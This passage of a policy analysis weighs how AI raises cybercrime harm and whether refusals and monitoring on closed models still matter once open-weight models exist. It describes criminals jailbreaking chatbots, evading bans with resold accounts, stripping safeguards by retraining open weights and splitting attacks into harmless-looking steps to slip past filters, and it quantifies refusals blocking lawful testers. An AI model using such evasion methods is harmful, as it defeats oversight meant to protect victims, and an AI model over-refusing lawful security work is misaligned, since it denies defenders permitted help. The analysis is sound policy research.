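| Sabotage of a major electricity company | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
| Spying on a weapons maker | OC5 | Not higher | Lower |

Total harm rose most for phishing by amateurs. Otherwise, AI did not consistently favour low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. The number of attacks rose most for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. That helps explain why data theft did more harm even though its success rate did not rise.

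Murray and colleagues found no clear sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move up to larger companies. More gangs attacked smaller companies, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the electricity scenarios, more attackers went after major companies, especially with an AI that could solve every test task, but successful attacks on them increased less than those on regional companies.

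To see which factor mattered most, Murray and colleagues credited each one in proportion to the logarithm of its increase. If the number of attackers doubled and the chance of success rose by half, for example, harm would triple and the number of attackers would get 63% of the credit. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and a factor that was crucial in one could be negligible in another.

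The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. Claude reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. This fits poorly with British officials' description of attackers in autumn 2026 as faster, cheaper and more persistent.

### How far to trust the estimates

Claude's simulated experts probably distorted the comparison between more attackers and better ones. When Murray and colleagues compared them with human experts on the ransomware scenario, their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected AI to increase total harm much more, in some cases by over ten times as much. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low for every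 factor except the chance of success.

The two results in which AI reduced harm are also doubtful. Claude's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges left out some very high values, and this lowered the average.

The uncertainty within a scenario can be larger than the effect of AI. For ransomware against smaller companies, Claude's estimates of total harm with 2025 AI ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, with a most likely value of $103 million. With an AI able to solve every test task, the most likely value rose to $196 million.

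That higher value is probably the better guide to late 2026. The best scores Murray and colleagues used for 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. If AI's cyber abilities doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, they would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026. The strongest models have exceeded that trend.

Two sets of test tasks are also limited evidence for estimating so many factors, and neither measures how well AI can negotiate a ransom, for instance. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone replying for the project said this was probably its main limitation and that simulated networks and data on real incidents would be added. The estimates also assume that defenders don't improve their defences in response to AI. If defenders do, the estimates are too high.

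Attacks that nobody can carry out yet are the hardest to fit into this method. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the number of such attacks without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase gives zero. The study can therefore cover cases where AI makes existing attacks more common or more successful, but it is little help with case B of the invented country, where the best attackers learn to do something new.

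### A thousand novices and ten experts

Either more attackers or better ones can do more harm, as an invented example shows. A thousand novices each make 20 attempts a year, and 1% of the attempts succeed. Ten experts each make five attempts, and 20% succeed.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 20 | 1% | $20,000 | $4 million |
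| Experts | 10 | 5 | 20% | $5 million | $50 million |
| Twice as many novices | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | $20,000 | $8 million |
| More successful experts | 10 | 5 | 30% | $5 million | $75 million |
| More and better novices | 5,000 | 20 | 2% | $60,000 | $120 million |

At the start, novices carry out 200 of the 210 successful attacks but cause only 7% of the damage. Police counting incidents would therefore see novices as the main problem, while insurers adding up losses would worry about the experts.

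If AI only doubles the number of novices, harm rises by $4 million. If it raises the experts' chance of success from 20% to 30%, harm rises by $25 million. It would take more than 6,000 additional novices to add that much harm.

The answer changes in the last row, where AI brings in five times as many novices, doubles their chance of success and triples the damage each success does. Each increase seems modest next to the experts' lead, but together they multiply the novices' harm by 30. The novices now cause more harm than the experts, even if the experts have improved too.

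Novices also have more room to improve. The experts could raise their success rate at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%, while the novices could in theory raise theirs a hundredfold. Experts who already succeed most of the time can do much more harm only by attacking more often or choosing bigger targets.

These figures assume that the average successful attack does the same damage however many people attack. That average may fall if newcomers compete for the same victims, or if the best targets are already under attack. The total harm novices do would then grow more slowly than their numbers.

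### A few attacks cause much of the damage

Real losses vary much more than the fixed amounts in the example. NotPetya alone caused more than $10 billion in damage, which would take the thousand novices in the example 2,500 years to match.

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that in a database of cyber incidents, about 85% cost less than $2 million each, 1.4% cost more than $100 million, and 0.17% cost more than $1 billion. Out of 10,000 such incidents, the 17 largest would together cost more than $17 billion, while the 8,500 smallest would together cost less than that.

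Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. The average loss in the database was larger than at least 90% of the losses. Small losses often go unreported, so they probably make up a larger share of incidents than the database shows. But thousands of missing $20,000 incidents would add less to the total than a single $1 billion incident.

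Older data show why the largest incidents matter so much. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that the chance of an incident in which at least V people's personal details were lost was proportional to 1/V^0.7. Incidents ten times as large were only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size accounted for the loss of about twice as many people's details as the step below.

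In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz also found heavy tails in complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a police force, so the pattern is not limited to databases of company losses.

Heavy tails are one reason to worry about the number of attackers as well as their skill. If every successful attack had the same small chance of becoming a disaster, more attacks would bring more disasters. With Maillart and Sornette's figures, doubling the number of incidents would make the largest one about 2.7 times as large, even if no attacker improved. But novices are probably less likely than experts to cause an attack like NotPetya. It depended on the NSA's EternalBlue exploit, and few novices have anything comparable.

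### Why averages can hide a higher ceiling

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 were so heavy-tailed that the usual formulas give an infinite average. The world's total wealth limits real losses, but the average of past losses is still a poor guide to future ones because a single new record loss can change it drastically.

Suppose the best attackers have a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. Their expected harm is $100 million a year, 25 times what the thousand novices cause. But there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, and anyone who looked only at losses in those years would see just the novices' $4 million a year.

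If AI triples the yearly chance of a disaster to 3%, expected harm rises by $200 million a year, but the chance of a decade without one is still 74%. Data on past losses might not show a large increase in danger for years, while an increase in novices' attacks would show up within months. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme events poorly and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount.

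*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), by John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the AI policy organisation GovAI, takes this approach. It covers worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Halstead and Righetti identified the main bottleneck as the exploit, which has to work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without any action by the user.

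Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI removed this bottleneck for many attackers. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The report calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because few people took part.

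The WannaCry and NotPetya worms could have done more damage than they did. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, although it spread worldwide. GovAI estimates that the worst versions of these two attacks could plausibly have caused around $100 billion in damage.

These experts were asked about moderately skilled attackers. In the report's main scenario, AI enables a quarter of them to develop exploits that only elite teams could make before. This is case C of the invented country, where the best attackers get no better but many more people reach the upper levels. When each successful attack does so much damage, a small increase in the number of people who can attack at that level can matter more than thousands of new phishers.

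Some disasters would be far larger than anything attackers have caused so far. In another report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to leave about 100 million people without electricity for a week. That is 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. More attackers using today's methods would not cause disruption on that scale unless they could coordinate in huge numbers, so the danger depends mainly on how much AI improves the best attackers.

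### Who pays for each kind of harm

Small and medium-sized organisations bear much of the harm from ordinary criminals. Murray and colleagues cite figures in which about 62% of ransomware attacks hit companies with 11 to 1,000 employees. They chose $815,000 as the average damage to the smaller companies in their model. That is about 8% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, but less than 0.1% for one that takes in $1 billion. A dollar total counts these losses equally, even though the loss at the smaller company may put people out of work.

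The criminals receive about a fifth of that $815,000. The rest is the cost of recovery, including lost business and staff time, which victims bear even if they refuse to pay.

Money is an even poorer measure of harm when criminals steal private information. Murray and colleagues list the real case of the Vastaamo breach, in which a hacker blackmailed therapy patients. They class this kind of attack as OC2, meaning that one to three people with about $10,000 could carry it out.

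Attacks on critical infrastructure mostly harm people who were not the direct target. In the study's scenario of sabotage at a major electricity company, about a million customers lose power, and hospitals or water systems that depend on electricity could suffer too. Ransomware can have similar effects. After an attack in July 2021, the South African transport company Transnet declared that it could not meet its obligations at several container terminals, including the port of Durban, and businesses that relied on the ports suffered as a result.

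Much of the harm from spying falls on governments and the public, and this harm rarely appears in damage totals. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (March 2026) reviewed 27 estimates. It counts money that criminals steal or extort, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence. It leaves out stolen trade secrets and harm to national security because these are hard to measure. That is reasonable for a study of crime, but a comparison based on such totals will understate the harm that the most capable attackers do.

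### How many small attacks can help a few large ones

The formula treats novices and experts separately, but the same defenders have to deal with both. Suppose a security team can investigate 100 alarms a day. If it receives 80, it can investigate them all. If AI-assisted novices raise the number to 200, it can investigate only half. If the team can't tell which alarms are serious, an expert who sets off one alarm, and would previously have been caught, now has an even chance of escaping notice.

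In the earlier example, the original thousand novices directly cause only $4 million in damage. If doubling the number of novices distracted defenders enough for experts to succeed 30% of the time instead of 20%, the experts would cause another $25 million in damage, about six times the direct harm from the new novices. The effect may be much smaller in practice because security teams sort alarms by importance and increasingly use AI to help. Novice attacks can also help defenders if a break-in that costs a company little persuades it to fix a weakness that an expert would have used.

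Defenders' workload was already growing before the latest AI agents appeared. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) reports that malicious attacks have nearly doubled since before the pandemic and that cyber insurance claims rose by about 40% in 2024. It also reports that large losses have become more frequent and more severe.

AI also adds to the work of fixing software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that models may uncover years of accumulated flaws faster than people can fix them. A security team that spends its week installing fixes has less time to look for a skilled intruder who is already inside.

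The police face a similar limit. If they can investigate 50 serious cases a year and receive 100, each attacker has a 50% chance of facing an investigation. If cases rise to 400 and the police have no more staff, the chance falls to 12.5%. Novices and experts both become less likely to be arrested, unless the police can tell which cases matter most or find a shared supplier whose removal stops many attackers at once.

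## Do safeguards against novices still matter once capable attackers have open-weight models?

Refusals, account bans and other safeguards on closed models can keep some people away from a dangerous ability. They protect nobody, though, if the same people can easily get a similar ability elsewhere. Zhuo and colleagues argue that this has already happened. Combined with the history of crime kits, their reasoning gives an argument with three premises:

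1. Capable attackers can run open-weight models without working safeguards.
2. Someone will package these models in tools that novices can use.
3. A novice whom a closed model refuses can switch to one of these tools at little cost.

If all three are true, refusals by closed models merely inconvenience attackers, and lawful users bear most of the cost.

### Capable attackers can do without closed models

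Zhuo and colleagues explain why each of the main safeguards fails against someone who has a model's files. Developers can remove attack code from the training data, but a model that reasons well about software can work out attacks it has never seen. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the files can cheaply retrain it. Filters that check a model's answers work only if whoever runs the model keeps them switched on. Developers also can't update the safeguards of a model that people have already downloaded.

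Tests by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton suggest that open-weight models are good enough for much of an attacker's work. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that almost every model, open or closed, American or Chinese, found a flaw the testers had planted. Nine leading models also searched a large software library for a real, unknown flaw, and none found one.

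Closed models may still have an advantage in longer attacks. Only one of the 18 models that Booz Allen Hamilton tested could carry out a complete attack, though many of the others could find flaws, write exploits and gain access. The company also found that the software connecting a model to hacking tools can make the model far more effective. A skilled group can build such software to make up for some of an open-weight model's weaknesses.

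The first premise is largely right. The main objection is that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so attackers who rely on them lack the newest abilities. That is true, but capable attackers can also steal or buy access to closed models. However, the premise concerns people who could attack before they had AI, and safeguards against novices could never have done much about them.

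### Packaging the models for novices

Until the end of 2025, criminal forums showed little sign of the packaging that the second premise predicts. Hughes and colleagues report that when forum members asked for an AI tool that could browse websites like a person, others usually told them to use legitimate companies' agents. So a closed service was often the easiest tool for a novice to get, and its safeguards applied to many of the people who might misuse it.

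Artex, a security tool that anyone could copy, changed this in the summer of 2026. It came ready to use, so criminals did not have to develop or sell a tool of their own. Martin adds that attackers reportedly used Artex to break into the European Commission's systems in October 2026, which shows that the tool works on serious targets but not that a novice used it.

The second premise is therefore much stronger than it was a year earlier. A novice still has to hear about the tool, install it, connect it to a model and find somewhere to run it. These steps are easy for a programmer but may be too much for a teenager who has only used a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues wrote that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to install, but that this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

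### How much trouble refusals caused in RAND's trial

The third premise is the most important, because the argument fails if many people give up when a model refuses. Aguirre and colleagues report that in RAND's randomised trial, models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of the people refused needed three or more follow-ups. About 78 people had AI, so roughly 39 met a refusal and 16, or one in five of everyone with AI, needed at least three follow-ups.

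On this evidence, refusals slow people down more than they stop them, and the delay is small for someone determined to continue. If each follow-up takes two minutes, three take six minutes of the eight hours that participants had.

But the trial is probably weak evidence of how many criminals would give up. The participants knew their work was lawful and had agreed to do it. A would-be criminal might take a refusal as a sign that someone is watching and stop, or might try harder because there is money to be made. The participants also had no reason to look for another model, so the trial did not measure switching.

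The refusal figures may also be out of date. When RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, it solved every one with only simple instructions, so any safeguards that applied did not stop it. However, the challenges were practice exercises, and a model may reasonably help with an exercise but refuse to attack a real company.

Aguirre and colleagues still advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber abilities. Developers can do both only if they can tell would-be attackers from other users, or make misuse harder without making lawful work much harder.

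### What criminals wrote about safeguards

Criminals' complaints suggest that safeguards were a nuisance. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had some early success bypassing the restrictions of mainstream chatbots, but that many were frustrated from late 2024 onwards. Methods that worked became hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Members found the Chinese model DeepSeek less restrictive than American models.

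Some members turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where a method of removing restrictions keeps working because nobody updates the model. They generally found these models slower and far less useful, and the models needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards add enough cost and effort to keep novices from using AI for crime on a large scale, even though people can often get round them. They warned, however, that safeguards cannot deter motivated attackers.

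*AI has yet to transform cybercrime*, a summary of the study by the University of Strathclyde, one of the universities behind it, credits the chatbots' safeguards with "significant effects in reducing harm". The study shows only that safeguards annoyed criminals, and it could not measure how many crimes they prevented.

Novices probably did so little with AI mainly because the models of the time were not good enough, or because novices did not know what to ask. Even WormGPT and similar unrestricted chatbots seem to have been of little use to them. Better models and ready-made agents would remove these obstacles, and safeguards would then matter more than they did in 2025.

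Fake sexual images are a clearer case of safeguards limiting harm. In 2023 one forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real people for $1 each, which suggests that many buyers could not easily make them themselves. In early 2026 the image generator of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let ordinary users make such images with very few restrictions, and the abuse led to calls for a ban on the platform. People could already make these images, but far more did so once it took no effort or skill. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of such images as a rough measure of how well safeguards work.

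### When police made attacks harder to rent

Booter services, which rent out attacks, provide better data on whether people switch to alternatives. Most customers have little skill, a month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and there are many rival services. If making crime a little harder has no effect when alternatives are easy to find, it should have had no effect in this market.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured what happened when police and others interfered with this market. They used records from decoy computers, which attackers had unknowingly used to send traffic to their victims, and the attack totals that booters displayed on their own websites. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and seasonal changes, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. Each of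 the five falls they found followed a widely known event.

| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A large forum, HackForums, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in a case about the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other police action (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
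| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The HackForums closure comes closest to showing the effect of friction alone. It did not take any booter offline, but customers lost the place where they had found and compared services, and the effect lasted longer than any other in the table. Collier and colleagues were careful about claiming causation, because other events could have contributed to the falls.

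An advertising campaign gives stronger evidence, because attacks on Britain can be compared with attacks on the United States. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues inferred that the adverts had mainly kept new users from starting.

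People were also reluctant to change how they paid. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Attacks did not necessarily fall by 89%, because some of the other customers may have moved to rival services and vDOS probably remained profitable.

A later, larger operation had more mixed results. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after police took about half of all working booters offline in December 2022. Over half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, then recovered within about six weeks. Police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, with little effect on the number of attacks.

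The lost visitors suggest that many customers did not follow a booter to its new address, even when the address was nearly identical to the old one. But total attacks recovered, so some customers must have found other services, or those who remained must have attacked more. The third premise is wrong about how quickly people switch, since the market took weeks to recover, but it is closer to the truth over a few months.

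Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that it would be a win in itself if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers and gamers. Safeguards against novices can have a similar effect on AI misuse, reducing casual use even if committed criminals continue.

The comparison with AI is limited because a seizure is a single event from which the market can recover, whereas a developer can keep refusing the same kind of request for years. On the other hand, many booter customers were gamers who wanted to annoy an opponent, and someone who hopes to earn $50,000 from ransomware has more reason to look for another tool. Closing Webstresser left its rivals open and had a small, short effect, as might happen if only one AI company refused dangerous requests. Wider action had longer effects, which suggests that safeguards work better when all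 the leading closed services have them.

### What the rise in attacks says about safeguards

The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 is the best evidence for the argument that safeguards are futile. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* links the rise partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers, so attackers had evidently found ways to use AI without the cooperation of any developer of closed models.

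Safeguards on closed models do nothing when attackers use an open-weight model, but they still apply when attackers buy access to a closed model from an illegal reseller. The resale trade is therefore partly a sign that those safeguards need improvement. It also suggests that some attackers prefer closed models enough to break the law to get them. The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on open-weight models and how many on resold access.

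The NCSC also did not say how many of the attackers were novices. If most were experienced, we can learn little from the rise about safeguards aimed at beginners. And a count of attacks cannot include people who gave up after a model refused to help.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or with older technology such as web search. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if a search engine finds the same advice. Kapoor and colleagues argued that much earlier research on misuse had not made this comparison properly.

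Researchers need a comparison group to measure marginal risk. For example, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared how novices with language models and novices with only the internet performed on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity.

By the same reasoning, the marginal benefit of safeguards is the harm they prevent, given everything else that attackers can get. In these terms, the futility argument is that safeguards on closed models have zero marginal benefit. That would be true only if everyone who met a refusal immediately switched to an alternative that was as good and as easy to use. If some people give up, lose time or make do with a worse tool, the benefit is above zero, though it may still be too small to justify the safeguards.

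Marginal reasoning can mislead when several developers apply it separately. Suppose three companies each have an equally dangerous model and are deciding whether to publish the weights. Each can truthfully say that its own release would add no risk if the other two publish. But if all three publish for this reason, attackers get a model they would not have had if all three had held back. The same problem applies to safeguards. A company that removes its model's refusals because a rival's model has none gives the rival the same excuse for not adding them.

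### What closed services can do besides refusing

A refusal happens within a single conversation, but a developer can also monitor an account over days or weeks. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can break an attack into steps that each look harmless. This seriously weakens a filter that checks one request at a time. A developer who sees all the steps together is more likely to recognise the attack, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts or services.

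Monitoring also helps the public learn how criminals use AI. We know about the seller who needed Claude to write ransomware, and the criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations, because Anthropic could see how they used its service. If the two had run an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators would have had to work out the role of AI from traces on the victims' computers.

Account bans cost attackers money even when the attackers return with new accounts. Hughes and colleagues saw an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and frequent requests for help avoiding bans. Suppose a resold account costs $20 and lasts three days before the developer bans it. An attacker who needs AI all the time would spend $200 a month. A successful ransomware gang would hardly notice this expense, but it might discourage a beginner who has not earned anything yet, like most of LockBit's affiliates.

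A closed service's records can also help the police. Hughes and colleagues describe chatbots as a control point where law enforcement could observe what criminals do. The police could use an AI company's records to warn individual users, as they did with LabHost's. This reduces privacy, because the company has to collect information about all its users to find a few criminals.

### Giving defenders a head start

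A developer that controls access can also choose who gets a new ability first. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected users when it announced the model in April 2026. Such a release is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Six months after the announcement, the best open-weight model still scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities.

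Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that a new model can find, and defenders with a head start fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. About 590 would be left after five months and about 430 after eight. Attackers who then got a similar model would have roughly half as many flaws to exploit, and this benefit would last after the restriction stopped working. The benefit would depend on whether users installed the fixes.

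Restricting the strongest model to selected users probably leaves out small companies with no security staff, which are also unlikely to install fixes quickly. It also does nothing about abilities that weaker public models already have, such as the ability to solve RAND's challenges.

Zhuo and colleagues have doubts about safeguards, but they also propose a form of restricted access. They want defenders to build AI agents that are good at attacking, keep them inside closely supervised practice networks, and use the findings to train agents that only defend. They argue that defenders must master these offensive abilities before adversaries do.

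This proposal is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the futility argument. Zhuo and colleagues warn that restricted models can leak or that others can build similar ones, but both could also happen with their own attack agents. The proposal makes sense if keeping an ability from attackers for a limited time is worthwhile, but then safeguards on closed models may be worthwhile for the same reason.

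### What safeguards cost defenders

Security testers and criminals often ask for the same thing. A company that wants to know whether its website is safe has to try to break in, and a model cannot easily verify whether the person asking owns the website. RAND's trial illustrates a drawback of refusals as well as their benefit, because everyone who was refused was taking part in lawful research.

Even an accurate safeguard can refuse more defenders than attackers, because defenders far outnumber attackers. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for help breaking into a system, 9,900 from lawful testers and 100 from criminals. If the safeguard refuses 80% of the criminal requests and 5% of the lawful ones, it stops 80 criminal requests and 495 lawful ones, or about six lawful requests for every criminal one. Whether the safeguard is worth using depends on how much harm each criminal would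 have done and how much each tester loses.

If the 80 criminals switch to an open-weight model, the safeguard achieves nothing and the testers still lose time. Testers can switch too, but they would then be defending with a weaker model than they might have had, against attackers who may have stolen access to a better one.

Developers can reduce this problem by giving approved users a less restricted model. The Next Web describes a model that declined a task because it had no credentials, but a version adapted for security work carried it out. The example shows that a refusal in one setting is poor evidence of what a model will do in another, so developers have to test each version separately.

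Approval requires developers to check applicants, some of whom will lie, and an independent researcher may find it harder to prove good intentions than an employee of a large security company. Safeguards can also give organisations a false sense of safety. According to Martin, the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and such practice works whichever model the attacker uses.

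### What a delay is worth

The benefit of safeguards depends on the novices who give up rather than find another way to attack. In an invented example, a new closed model would enable 2,000 novices to attack, each causing $4,000 of harm a month. If the model refuses to help, 60% give up and 40% find stolen access or another tool. After eight months, an open-weight model becomes as good and as easy to use, and the safeguards stop having any effect.

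The harm averted is:

2,000 novices × 60% × $4,000 a month × 8 months = $38.4 million

The 40% who switch still cause $25.6 million of harm over the same period, so anyone looking only at attacks would see many novices using AI and might conclude that safeguards had failed.

The next table varies the share who give up and the lag. The latest estimates of the lag for cyber tasks are shorter than eight months, so the five-month column is probably the better guide to late 2026.

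| Share who give up | 2-month lag | 5-month lag | 8-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.6 million | $4 million | $6.4 million | $9.6 million |
| 30% | $4.8 million | $12 million | $19.2 million | $28.8 million |
| 60% | $9.6 million | $24 million | $38.4 million | $57.6 million |
| 90% | $14.4 million | $36 million | $57.6 million | $86.4 million |

No study has measured the share who give up. The booter market suggests that it is well above zero at first and shrinks as people find alternatives. If it fell steadily from 60% to zero over the eight months, the harm averted would be half as much, $19.2 million.

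The example is pessimistic in assuming that safeguards become useless as soon as an open-weight model catches up. Some people will keep using the chatbot they know, and some will never learn to run anything else. The example also covers only one model. If developers keep releasing stronger closed models, open-weight models will always lack some of their abilities, and safeguards can delay attackers' access to each one.

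The estimate optimistically assumes that novices who give up do no harm. Some would have used an ordinary phishing kit instead. If each of them still caused $1,000 of harm a month that way, the safeguards would avert only $3,000 per person, and the total harm averted would fall to $28.8 million.

The calculation should also include the costs to defenders. Suppose that 50,000 lawful users each lose an hour of work a month to refusals, and that an hour is worth $80. That costs $4 million a month, or $32 million over eight months, which leaves a net benefit of $6.4 million. If only 30% of the novices gave up, the safeguards would cost $12.8 million more than they saved.

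With these numbers, safeguards are worthwhile if more than half of the novices give up. The length of the lag does not affect this threshold, provided that the developer relaxes the safeguards once they stop working, because the benefits and the burden on defenders both build up month by month. A longer lag does increase the total net benefit or harm. Halving the burden on defenders, for instance by approving professional testers in advance, would lower the threshold to a quarter of the novices.

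### Why biological misuse is different

In the cybercrime example, the harm is spread evenly across many attackers, so stopping 60% of them prevents 60% of the harm. Biological misuse could be very different, because one additional capable person might start an epidemic that kills millions.

Suppose ten people would try to cause such an epidemic if a model could guide them, and each would have a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one epidemic is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If safeguards stop six of the ten, the chance falls to about 3.9%. That reduction is very valuable, but the remaining risk would still be unacceptable, whereas a society can tolerate the 40% of phishing that similar safeguards would leave.

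The most dangerous would-be biological attackers may also be the least likely to give up. Someone prepared to cause an epidemic will probably not stop because a chatbot refuses, and may spend months learning to run another model. If only two of the ten gave up, the chance of an epidemic would still be about 7.7%. Safeguards on closed models can therefore be highly effective against casual users and still leave most of the danger.

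Releasing an open-weight model is therefore a more serious decision in biology than in cybersecurity. If a company publishes a model that helps cybercriminals, software makers can fix many of the flaws it finds, and most victims can recover. If a published model could guide someone through making a dangerous virus, nobody could recall the files, and developing and distributing a vaccine would take far longer than installing a software update.

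Some cyberattacks are closer to the biological case. A GovAI study of computer worms covers attacks that could each cause $10 billion or more in damage. The damage from one such worm would be more than 250 times the savings in the example above. For these attacks, whether safeguards stop the few people who could succeed matters more than how many people they discourage.
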